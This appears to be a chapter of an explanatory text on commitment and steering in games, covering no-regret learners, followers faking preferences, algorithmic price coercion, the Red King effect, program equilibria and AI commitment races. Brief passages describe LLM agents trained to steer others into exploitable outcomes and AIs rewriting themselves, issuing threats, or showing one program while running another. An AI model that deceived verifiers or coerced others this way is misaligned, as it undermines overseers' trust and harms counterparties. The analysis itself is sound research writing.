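So far the planner has known the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that a planner without this knowledge cannot always reach the leader's value. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the planner uses, some no-regret learner will keep the planner well below the leader's value in one of them. A learner can make some unprofitable moves without losing its no-regret guarantee, and these moves can hide its payoffs from the planner.

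The planner can succeed if it knows more about how the learner adjusts. It needs a good estimate of how the learner will respond to each of its policies, but not the exact payoffs. In the Up-Down game, that means finding how often it must play Down before the learner prefers Right. If the learner always shifts toward the action that is currently better, the planner can start by playing Down half the time, see which way the learner moves, and keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten trials locate the switching point to within a tenth of a percentage point. The planner then commits to playing Down slightly more often than that. Zhang and colleagues proved that steering works against this kind of learner if it has only two actions, and against one other common type if the planner knows its settings.

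Even a fully informed planner may be unable to find the best sequence of moves against a learner, because each move also changes the learner's later responses. Computing the best commitment is easy by comparison, as it was for the airport police when they faced a single type of attacker. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) asked whether an efficient method exists for planning against mean-based learners. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that, for a broad range of these learners, every efficient method falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round in some games, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

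The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network with no two connected. In the game, the planner must spend rounds preparing each point before profiting from it, and the learner can respond in ways that cut the planner's reward if the planner prepares two connected points. A planner who could find a nearly optimal sequence of moves could therefore solve the network problem.

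This result is about the hardest cases. Planning is easy in a small game like the one above, and also in zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the planner can play a best response to the learner's current odds in each round, and its average payoff will approach the best possible as the game gets longer.

If both players plan ahead, one who knows all the payoffs can keep an advantage over one who doesn't. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated games in which each player chooses an algorithm for the whole game. A player who knows all the payoffs can earn its leader's value in some equilibrium. In some cases, no equilibrium gives an opponent who starts out unsure of the payoffs its own leader's value on average. Either the opponent never learns enough, or it can't profit from what it learns, because if it could, the informed player would have chosen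 an algorithm that revealed less. When both players start out unsure, better information doesn't guarantee an advantage. In some cases, only the player who knew less at the start reaches its leader's value, because it can work out the rest of the game faster.

### Followers who fake their preferences

A leader who learns the follower's payoffs by watching its responses gives the follower a reason to respond misleadingly. In the earlier example with two airport terminals, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at A, while the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 3 if it succeeds at B.

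Suppose the attacker behaves as if he gains 1 at A and 3 at B, the same amounts the defender loses. The defender then thinks the game is zero-sum and guards A only a quarter of the time, which would leave an attacker with those payoffs indifferent between the terminals, but the real attacker strikes A.

| | Guard at A | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender knows the real payoffs | Just under 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
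| Attacker fakes his payoffs | 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The defender loses as much as in the simultaneous game, so the deception removes the whole benefit of leading. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier findings that, under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception is always to make a security game look zero-sum.

In other games, a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The follower pretends that it will respond in the way that hurts the leader most to every policy except the one it wants the leader to choose. In the Up-Down game, it can pretend that it will play Right only if the leader plays Down at least 99 per cent of the time. The leader then commits to exactly 99 per cent and averages 3.01 instead of 3.5, while the follower's average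 rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

The follower has to keep acting on its false preferences, which also makes the deception very hard to detect. Chen and colleagues showed that the follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs at first. It can efficiently find the best deception by trying different false preferences and observing what the leader commits to in response to each. This works only if the leader treats each trial as a new opponent, as an online platform might if one customer opened many accounts. The leader can try to anticipate deception when designing its policy, but even approximating the best policy is computationally hard.

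A follower can most easily mislead a learner about its preferences when it has many opportunities to act on false ones and loses little each time. A poacher can mislead rangers by setting snares in less profitable places for a season, but an attacker who expects to strike an airport only once can't build up a false pattern.

### Pricing software

Retailers increasingly let software set their prices, and some update them much faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied detailed price records from large online retailers. In a letter to the UK competition authority, they reported that the pricing systems of five large American retailers updated prices at intervals ranging from a week to within an hour. The faster firms reacted to the slower ones' price changes and charged substantially less.

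The slower firm is in effect a price leader, because it must keep its price while its rival responds. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that this gives it less reason to compete on price. In the earlier market for two brands of coffee, the slower firm would charge 60 and the faster one 57. The faster firm looks more competitive, even though its speed has raised both prices.

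*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that the faster firm can gain much more if it also commits to a rule for responding. Suppose its software reacts instantly and the firm rarely rewrites it. In the coffee market, the rule could be to charge 81 as long as the rival charges 89, and otherwise to charge whatever is most profitable given the rival's price.

| | Prices, faster firm first | Profits, faster firm first |
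|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 56 and 56 | 3,136 and 3,136 |
| Faster firm undercuts the slower one | 57 and 60 | 3,249 and 3,150 |
| Both agree to maximize total profit | 84 and 84 | 3,528 and 3,528 |
| Faster firm commits to the rule | 81 and 89 | 3,848 and 3,160 |

A rival that charges anything other than 89 is an ordinary price leader and earns at most 3,150. Charging 89 earns it 3,160, so it complies even if it cares only about immediate profit. The faster firm then earns more than it would in an equal cartel, without any agreement. This works only if the faster firm is bound by its rule. Once the rival is charging 89, the faster firm could earn 4,128 by dropping its price to about 64, and a rival that expected this would not charge 89.

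The rival may not know that it is being coerced. Suppose it makes small changes to its price and keeps those that raise its profit. Two firms that learned this way would both end up charging 56. Now suppose the faster firm instantly matches the learner's price. When the learner cuts its price by 1, it gains only half as many sales as it would if its rival's price stayed the same, so price cuts look less profitable. The learner gradually raises its price to 84, the cartel price. Brown and MacKay proved that a fast algorithm can push this kind of learner above competitive prices with a rule that is linear in the learner's price. In their simulations, rivals that used a learning rule quickly reached the coercive outcome.

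Software can also keep prices high without a rule for punishing price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a no-regret learner that competes with a planner to sell identical goods. Suppose production costs nothing, customers will pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper firm, and the planner picks a price between 0 and 1 at random each round. A learner that charges p makes a sale with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average and settles on a price of 1/2. The learner then averages 1/4 per round and the planner 1/8, although ordinary competition would drive both prices to almost zero. The planner can earn more by choosing its prices carefully, and the learner also benefits. Because neither firm's software contains threats, regulators who look only for threats would not detect how it keeps prices high.

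These models assume that firms leave the software alone. Normann, Rulié and colleagues tested this assumption in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) with 300 participants in Germany, who each played in five repeated markets. Some could hand over their pricing to a fixed algorithm for a whole market, while others could adopt it but override its prices. The algorithm charged the monopoly price and punished a deviation with one round of low prices. A participant who charged the monopoly price against it for two rounds earned 240, while one who undercut it and then accepted the punishment earned 210.

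Participants adopted the algorithm more often when they could override it, even though an algorithm that its user can overrule at any moment is a weak commitment. Many undercut the algorithm or overrode its prices, and adoption fell over time. By the last market, prices were significantly lower in both the group that could override the algorithm and the group that couldn't than in a third group that had no algorithm. Firms with more at stake may behave differently.

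### Training a player to shape another's learning

Littman and Stone suggested that a player might do better than tit for tat against a simple Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma by teaching it to cooperate, exploiting it for a few rounds, and then teaching it again. Designing such a plan by hand would require detailed knowledge of the learner's settings. Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that let a program discover how to influence another program's learning.

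An ordinary learner with settings θ₁ changes them to raise its own payoff V₁, treating the opponent's settings θ₂ as given. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed that it should instead raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × the slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

where the added term is the opponent's next learning step and η is the size of the step. The slope depends on θ₁, so the first player can also gain by changing what the opponent is about to learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners of this type mostly ended up defecting, while two learners trained with the new method found something close to tit for tat and cooperated.

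Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted opponent shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their trained models steered other learning models into exploitable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies, and toward better joint results in games where both sides could gain. Commitment gives no advantage in matching pennies because the game is zero-sum, so the advantage there came from exploiting how the opponent learned.

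## Species that evolve slowly and partners that evolve fast

Evolution can produce something like a commitment without anyone choosing or announcing it. When one of two interacting species evolves much more slowly, its behaviour stays nearly fixed while the other adapts to it. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued that in a mutualism (a relationship that benefits both species), the slower-evolving species is likely to get more than its share of the benefits.

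The name plays on the Red Queen effect, the more familiar idea that species in conflict must keep evolving just to keep up with each other. That idea is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place.

### A mutualism with two stable outcomes

Suppose members of two species meet in pairs, and each inherits either generous or selfish behaviour. If at least one of the pair is generous, both gain 2. A lone generous partner loses 1 from this gain, while two generous partners lose 0.5 each.

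| | Second is generous | Second is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| First is generous | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| First is selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

As in chicken, it is best to be selfish towards a generous partner, and the worst outcome comes when neither gives way.

Let x be the share of species 1 that is generous, and y the share of species 2. A generous member of species 1 averages 1 + y/2 and a selfish one averages 2y. These are equal when y is two-thirds. Below that threshold, generous individuals leave more offspring and generosity spreads in species 1. Above it, selfishness spreads. The same holds for species 2, so the shares change at the rates

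x: r₁ x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

y: r₂ y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x)

where r₁ and r₂ measure how fast each species evolves.

In each of the two stable outcomes, one species is entirely generous and gets 1, while the other is entirely selfish and gets 2. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. If both species evolve at the same speed, the two basins are the same size, and whichever species is less generous at the start ends up selfish.

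### How slowness moves the boundary

*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) gives an example in which species 1 evolves eight times more slowly than species 2. If half of each species is generous at first, both are below the threshold, so generosity spreads in both. By the time species 2 is two-thirds generous, species 1 has moved only from 50 to 51 per cent. Selfishness now pays in species 1, while generosity still pays in species 2, so species 1 eventually becomes entirely selfish and species 2 entirely generous.

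Slowness has the opposite effect if both species start 80 per cent generous. Selfishness then spreads in both, and generosity in species 2 falls to the threshold while species 1 is still 79 per cent generous. Species 2 then becomes selfish, and species 1 ends up generous.

The first kind of start is more common because the threshold is above one half. If all starting mixes are equally likely, the slower species gets the larger share about 60 per cent of the time in this example. If it hardly evolves, that figure approaches two-thirds, because species 2 then evolves a best response to species 1's starting mix, and that response is generosity whenever species 1 is less than two-thirds generous.

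In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann write that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species," letting it commit to threats. The fast species doesn't have to observe or understand the commitment, because natural selection acts on the payoffs its members actually receive. Bagwell's problem of a follower who dismisses an unexpected report therefore doesn't arise. But slowness commits a species to whatever it already does, which may not be the policy that would serve it best. A slow species that starts out very generous is stuck being generous, like the driverless car that always stops.

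### When the faster species gets more

A threshold below one half favours the faster species. In the table, two generous partners get 1.5 each. If they get k instead, the threshold becomes 1/(3 − k), which is below one half when k is less than 1. k could be this low if the partnership needs two different jobs done and generosity means taking the less rewarding one, because two generous partners would then leave the other job undone. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, note that Bergstrom and Lachmann's model already contained this reversal.

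Larger groups have a similar effect. Gokhale and Traulsen considered groups of 20 in which one generous participant is enough to produce the benefit for everyone. Selfishness is then safe unless nearly everyone else is selfish too, and the threshold falls from 67 per cent to 6.3 per cent. From most starting mixes, both species become more selfish, and the faster one becomes selfish first. With the same eightfold difference in speed, the slower species now usually ends up generous.

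Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, added a reward that grows with the number of cooperating individuals. The reward raises the threshold by making generosity worthwhile even when many others are generous. In their example, the faster species does better without a reward, and the slower one does better once the reward is large enough. The number of partners on each side also matters. In their simulations, a slow host with many fast-evolving partners, such as a fig with its wasps, can get the larger share. The faster side gains the advantage when many individuals on each side interact, as plants do with the fungi on their roots. Unequal payoffs can also shift the advantage in either direction.

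These models treat speed as a single number. Veller and colleagues separated four causes of slow evolution: long generations, rare mutations, a small population and weak selection, meaning that differences in payoff have little effect on how many offspring an individual leaves. They also modeled finite populations, in which a harmful mutation occasionally spreads by chance and pushes the two species out of a stable outcome. Over a long enough period, the species move back and forth between the two stable outcomes.

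Generation time and mutation rate then make almost no difference in the long run. A species that mutates more often leaves the outcome that is bad for it sooner, but it also leaves the good one sooner, and the two effects cancel. Weak selection and small populations do matter, but their long-run effect is the opposite of their short-run effect.

| Payoff when both are generous | Short run favours | Long run favours |
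|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Species under weaker selection | Species under stronger selection |
| 0.5 | Species under stronger selection | Species under weaker selection |

The reversal occurs because a species under weak selection adapts slowly but is also prone to drift. When two generous partners each get 1.5, a stable outcome breaks down most easily if the selfish species drifts into generosity, since its first generous members get 1.5 instead of 2. Weak selection makes this drift more likely, and the species then loses its advantage. When two generous partners each get only 0.5, the outcome usually breaks down most easily if the generous species drifts into selfishness, so weak selection helps that species leave the worse role.

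These effects can be large. With 100 individuals in each species and a payoff of 1.5, raising the strength of selection on one species from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent in its favoured outcome to time spent in the other by 35 per cent. But the effects appear only in the long run, which took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations to reach with populations of 50. The wait grows exponentially with population size when selection is strong, so species with large populations would probably stay in whichever outcome they reached first.

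### Slow hosts and their captive partners

Bergstrom and Lachmann left out the prisoner's dilemma. Frean and Abraham (2003) studied it in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, where the players are a slowly evolving host and the fast-breeding microbes inside it. Each side can help the other to any degree between 0 and 1. Full help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4, so both get 3 if both help fully.

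Suppose a host helps a microbe in proportion to the help the microbe gives, from nothing for no help up to H for full help. A microbe that goes from no help to full help gains 4H and loses 1, so natural selection leads the microbes to cooperate fully as long as H is above one quarter. A host that offers just over a quarter, which Frean and Abraham call a miser, gets almost 3.75, while its microbes get barely more than nothing.

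Like an extortioner, the miser keeps to a fixed rule for responding to its partner while the partner adapts. Frean and Abraham simulated 100 hosts with 25 microbes each, and let the microbes evolve for 25 generations each time one host was replaced. Misers took over the host population, and the microbes' average payoff fell below a tenth of the hosts'. Occasionally a mutant host offered too little, so its microbes stopped cooperating and the host died out. The host must also respond to each microbe separately. When hosts responded only to their microbes' average behaviour, cooperation collapsed on both sides, because a microbe that gave nothing received as much as its neighbours.

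Frean and Abraham point to the bacteria that fix nitrogen for peas, beans and other legumes. These bacteria reproduce well in the soil, but most hardly reproduce inside the plant's roots. Real hosts may have to give their microbes more than the model suggests, because some microbes can leave and a host that gives little may support fewer of them.

### Species in conflict

Evolving slowly doesn't help a host against a parasite, because the parasite gains what the host loses. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, describe this kind of evolution as a zero-sum game. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage until they become common themselves. Researchers have followed this cycle in freshwater snails and the worms that infect them. Parasites could exploit a host species that never changed, just as an opponent can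 exploit a rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock.

Veller and colleagues modelled the conflict as a game in which one species wins if their types match and the other wins if they don't. The losing species stays behind until it produces a useful mutation that spreads. If selection is strong and species 1 produces such mutations three times as often as species 2, species 1 is ahead three-quarters of the time. Faster evolution helped in the long run, whatever its cause. This agrees with the general result that a player gains nothing by committing in a zero-sum game.

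It doesn't follow that the species with shorter generations will always be ahead. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, examined the "life–dinner principle", which holds that prey should evolve better defences than predators evolve attacks, because a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

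b < (ap)² × (predators / prey) × (predators' other death rate / prey's other death rate)

where b measures how sensitive predators are to starvation, a is how often each predator attacks and p is the share of attacks that succeed. Prey usually outnumber their predators. Ten times as many prey per predator makes the limit on b ten times lower, because each prey animal is attacked less often while every predator still has to eat. The rarity of the enemy can therefore outweigh the difference between a life and a dinner.

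Their second model follows the evolution of running speed in both species. Selection weakens on both sides as the gap in speed grows, since a slightly faster rabbit gains little if every fox can still catch it. The gap often settles at a constant size, with both species getting faster at the same pace. Either species can be ahead, including the one with longer generations. In McLean and colleagues' model, a species still gains nothing by not evolving, but its position in the race depends on population sizes and causes of death as well as on how fast it evolves.

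### Evidence from nature

There is very little direct evidence for the Red King effect. A good test would measure how fast both partners in a mutualism evolve and how much each gains, and compare many pairs of species. The best-known genetic study, *Should we hail the Red King?* (Ametrano, Lumbsch and colleagues, 2022), measured only part of this. It compared about 2,000 genes in lichen-forming fungi, which live in partnership with algae or bacteria, with the same genes in related fungi that don't form lichens. It covered two groups of fungi that evolved to form lichens independently.

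Most protein-coding genes evolved more slowly in the lichen-forming fungi. In one group, the median gene accumulated 0.57 changes per site, compared with 0.70 in the group's relatives. But between 13 and 26 per cent of genes evolved faster in the lichen-forming fungi, as did most of the ribosomal genes, which build the cell's protein-making machinery.

Ametrano and colleagues had no data on how the benefits are divided or how fast the algae in these lichens evolve. They think the most likely cause of the slow evolution is that lichens grow slowly and have long generations. The study is therefore fair evidence that some mutualists evolve slowly, but hardly any evidence that evolving slowly gets them a larger share of the benefits. In Veller and colleagues' model, long generations also bring no advantage in the long run.

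Yale Scientific's *The Red King Effect* describes a genome study of ants that live in acacia thorns and defend the plant. The results appear to contradict the theory. Gao and colleagues list some partnerships in which the slower-evolving species seems dominant, such as lichens, and others in which the faster-evolving species seems dominant, such as grasses and the fungi inside them. Their model can produce either result depending on rewards and numbers of partners, so these examples can't confirm it unless someone measures those quantities first.

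### Minorities that learn faster

The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have applied the argument to groups of people, and O'Connor named the result the cultural Red King effect. In this version, people learn from experience how to treat members of another group, and a minority learns faster because its members meet people from the majority more often than people in the majority meet them.

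Suppose one person in nine belongs to a minority and people meet at random. Eight in nine of the people a minority member meets are from the majority, while only one in nine of the people a majority member meets is from the minority, so minority members get eight times as much practice dealing with the other group. Segregation doesn't change this ratio, because every meeting between the groups involves one person from each, and the minority has fewer people to share those meetings.

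Suppose two people from different groups divide 10 points, and each demands either 4 or 6. If both demand 6, they get nothing. Demanding 4 always earns 4, and demanding 6 earns 6 when the other person demands 4, so the two demands earn the same on average when two-thirds of the other group demands 4. This is the same threshold as in the mutualism, and the same equations apply if people switch towards whichever demand has earned more. About 60 per cent of starting points lead to the majority taking 6. This requires people to treat the two groups differently, but nobody has to be prejudiced or more powerful.

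The effect reverses if the split is more unequal. With demands of 3 and 7, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and the faster-learning minority is more likely to end up with 7. In general, slow learning is an advantage only when the smaller demand is more than a third of the total. If people can also demand 5, an equal split becomes a third stable outcome.

One objection is that real groups don't start from a random point, so the size of a basin isn't the probability of an outcome. If most people in both groups begin by making modest demands, the minority will be the first to learn that it can ask for more. Another objection is that people don't learn only from their own encounters, and a majority that picks up its expectations from newspapers or gossip could adjust as quickly as the minority. The model also leaves out differences in wealth and power, so it offers one possible source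 of inequality without showing how much actual inequality it explains.

Unlike species, people can also see where the process is heading, and a minority could agree to hold out for 6. But in the example, by refusing, each minority member would lose 4 points in eight out of nine meetings, while each majority member would lose 6 points in only one out of nine.

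## AI agents that can read each other's code, and races to commit first

A species that evolves slowly is stuck with what it already does, but an AI agent might be able to choose a policy, bind itself to it and let others check that it has. People find it hard to bind themselves and to check whether others have. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post from 2009, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a traveller running out of water in a desert. A driver offers him a lift to town in return for $100 on arrival. Both are completely selfish, and the driver is an expert at reading faces. The traveller knows he will have no reason to pay once he reaches town, so he can't sincerely say yes, and the driver leaves him there. If the traveller's mind were a program, he could show the driver the line of code that pays on arrival, and both would gain.

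### Four ways for an AI to bind itself

| Method | Who can check it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing its code | Anyone who understands the code and knows that it is the code actually running | Whoever can replace the program before it acts |
| Rewriting itself | Anyone who can read the new version | The new version, if it wants to, or developers who kept a copy of the old one |
| Building a successor with fixed instructions | Anyone who can inspect the successor | The agent that built it, unless it gave up control |
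| Signing a contract that software enforces | Anyone who can read the contract | Nobody acting alone, if many independent computers run it |

Showing code works best when the code is short. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. To avoid this problem, a model can write a short program and use it to choose its actions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that such a program exposes the agent's whole policy, so regulators and automatic proof-checkers can examine it. But an agent could still show one program and run another.

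An agent that can rewrite itself can remove the temptation to break its word by changing what it wants. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks lasting commitments will be much easier for AIs than for humans because AIs can "just alter the code". In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), he compares them with Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who made a lifelong vow only after his father was murdered. But an agent that can rewrite itself once can usually do it again, so the commitment lasts only if the new version doesn't want to change back.

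An agent that can't rewrite itself may still be able to build a successor and hand it the decision, as Schelling's railway engineer did when he set the throttle and climbed down from the cab. Software contracts solve a different problem that Schelling raised. In his example, a house buyer commits to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't exceed it, but the seller could defeat this commitment by paying the third party to cancel the bet. If the buyer instead deposits the money with a program that runs on thousands of computers, there is nobody the seller can pay to cancel it. However, the program controls only the money it holds, and somebody has to enter the price the house sold for. People can use these contracts as easily as AIs can, so they give an AI no special advantage.

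### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Two agents that can read each other's code can both commit at the same time without crashing, because each commitment can depend on the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

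Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the repeated game. Here is a program that cooperates only with copies of itself:

```
read the opponent's code
if it is identical to this code: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), three earlier authors had described the same program, the first in 1984. It is now usually called CliqueBot.

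CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player adds a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

A later program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), bases its choice on what the opponent will do instead of how the opponent's code is written. It searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. An opponent can't exploit it, because if the opponent is going to defect, there is no valid proof that it will cooperate.

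The outcome is harder to see when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb avoids this. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "the two DupocBots cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that they cooperate. Both programs find that proof as long as they search far enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote out results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

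A program can also run its opponent's code instead of proving things about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. If the probability is 5 per cent, two such programs need an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates outright, and then all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it could have got by cooperating. The method is easy to use on code that nobody can interpret, but with three players each simulation usually starts two more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

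In practice, programs have struggled to analyse each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Analysis was so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to judge what an opponent's code does without a formal proof. This makes the method practical but loses DupocBot's guarantee, and an opponent could write code designed to mislead the model.

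Partial information about an opponent's program may be enough to support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a probability estimate of which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information increased both the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could support and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread. With no information, the model reduces to the ordinary game.

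Readable code can support unfair outcomes just as well. Suppose a greedy program cooperates half the time with an opponent that always cooperates with it, and defects against everyone else. An opponent that reads this code and adapts will always cooperate, because it gets 1.5 that way and only 1 by defecting. The greedy program then gets 4. The extortioners in the repeated game needed hundreds of rounds to teach their opponents a similar lesson. But if both players submit the greedy program, neither faces an opponent that always cooperates, so both defect and get 1. Each player would therefore like to submit a greedy program first and have the other read it.

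### How a simple program wins at chicken

Suppose a program that always goes straight plays chicken against an agent that can predict it perfectly. The agent sees that the program will go straight whatever the agent does, so it swerves, as it would for a driver without a steering wheel.

The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience, as *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) recounts. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* looks at the 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two choices and can rank all four outcomes. In six of them, including chicken, one player's omniscience gives the opponent its best outcome and leaves the omniscient player with a worse one, provided the opponent knows that the other player is omniscient.

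In a game that the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, a person and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the person. The person doesn't understand how the program works but has heard that it predicts very well, so the person writes down 9, and the program predicts this and writes down 1.

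Being able to predict its opponent doesn't hurt the clever agent once that opponent is fixed. If it couldn't predict the simple program at chicken and went straight 10 per cent of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, it would lose 1.9 on average instead of 1. Its ability to predict hurts it only if somebody chose the simple program because they expected the clever agent to predict it and give way.

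Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* disagreed about whether stupidity helps. One said that a rock wins at chicken because it has nothing to lose. Another replied that a rock with the usual preferences but no ability to act on them would behave the same way, so the rock can also be described as a player with no intelligence that wins. Both descriptions fit because the opponent responds only to what the rock will do. A clever agent that could make itself equally immovable would win as often, and could choose when to do it.

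### Predicting the predictor

The same difficulty appears in Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969. A predictor offers an agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one behind. An agent that takes just the closed box usually gets $1 million. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking just the closed one.

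Now suppose the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. It works out what is in the closed box, treats that as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, without simulating every step, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent with less computing power might have left with $1 million.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* formalizes both outcomes. The agent and the predictor each search for proofs about the other. In the first version, the predictor can search without limit, while the agent has a limited search but stronger axioms, which let it prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. The agent can then prove that the $1 million is there if and only if it takes one box, so it takes one. In the second version, the two swap methods, so the agent can search without limit but can't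 prove that the predictor is reliable. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000. More computing power therefore seems to hurt the agent only when it can't see how the prediction depends on its own choice. One commenter added that an agent unable to trust the predictor's reasoning might be right to take both boxes.

In chicken, the clever agent likewise treats the simple program's move as settled. This seems correct if somebody wrote the program years ago. But if the programmer was trying to anticipate the clever agent, what the program does depends on how such agents respond to programs like it.

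### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to any threat they believe, unless they care enough about their reputation. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can control what the other does.

Committing first means settling a policy before learning about the other agent's, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time. An agent that works out today what another will commit to next year has already learned about that commitment and will adjust to it. But thinking about the world and about other agents is also how an agent would discover which commitments are wise. Agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more before committing, yet each one gains by committing earlier, while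 it still knows little. Kokotajlo therefore expects some of them to make commitments that even a person could see were mistakes.

In his example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One considers the Nash bargaining solution fair, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

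These two ideas of fairness can give very different results. Suppose 100 units of energy are available. Agent A can use any amount, but agent B can use only 50, and if they fight, neither gets anything. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the energy in proportion to the most each could use, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A has committed to the second solution and B to the first, their demands add up to 116.7, more than the 100 available, even though neither was trying to exploit the other.

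The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives a simpler version in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each build a successor that always demands 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, and both have locked in the demand before they look. As with the drivers who both throw out their steering wheels, the outcome is worst when both have the power to commit.

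Each AI could instead demand 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent that knows about this exception can exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AIs will be able to make more devastating commitments, prove them more easily and sometimes avoid retaliation. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she could have bound herself to do it. He says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

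### Refusing to reward a commitment

Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a commitment. Suppose two players can share $10, and one commits to keeping $6. That player gains if the other always accepts the remaining $4, but both get nothing if the other always refuses. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths, so that demanding $6 earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an equal split.

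| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demanding player's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

In chicken, this means going straight slightly more than one time in 11 against a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel. The committed driver then averages just under 0, which is what both would average by obeying a traffic light. The driver using this policy averages about −1.82, instead of the −1 from always swerving. The policy lowers that driver's payoff only if the opponent commits without foreseeing it, because an opponent who foresees it keeps the steering wheel.

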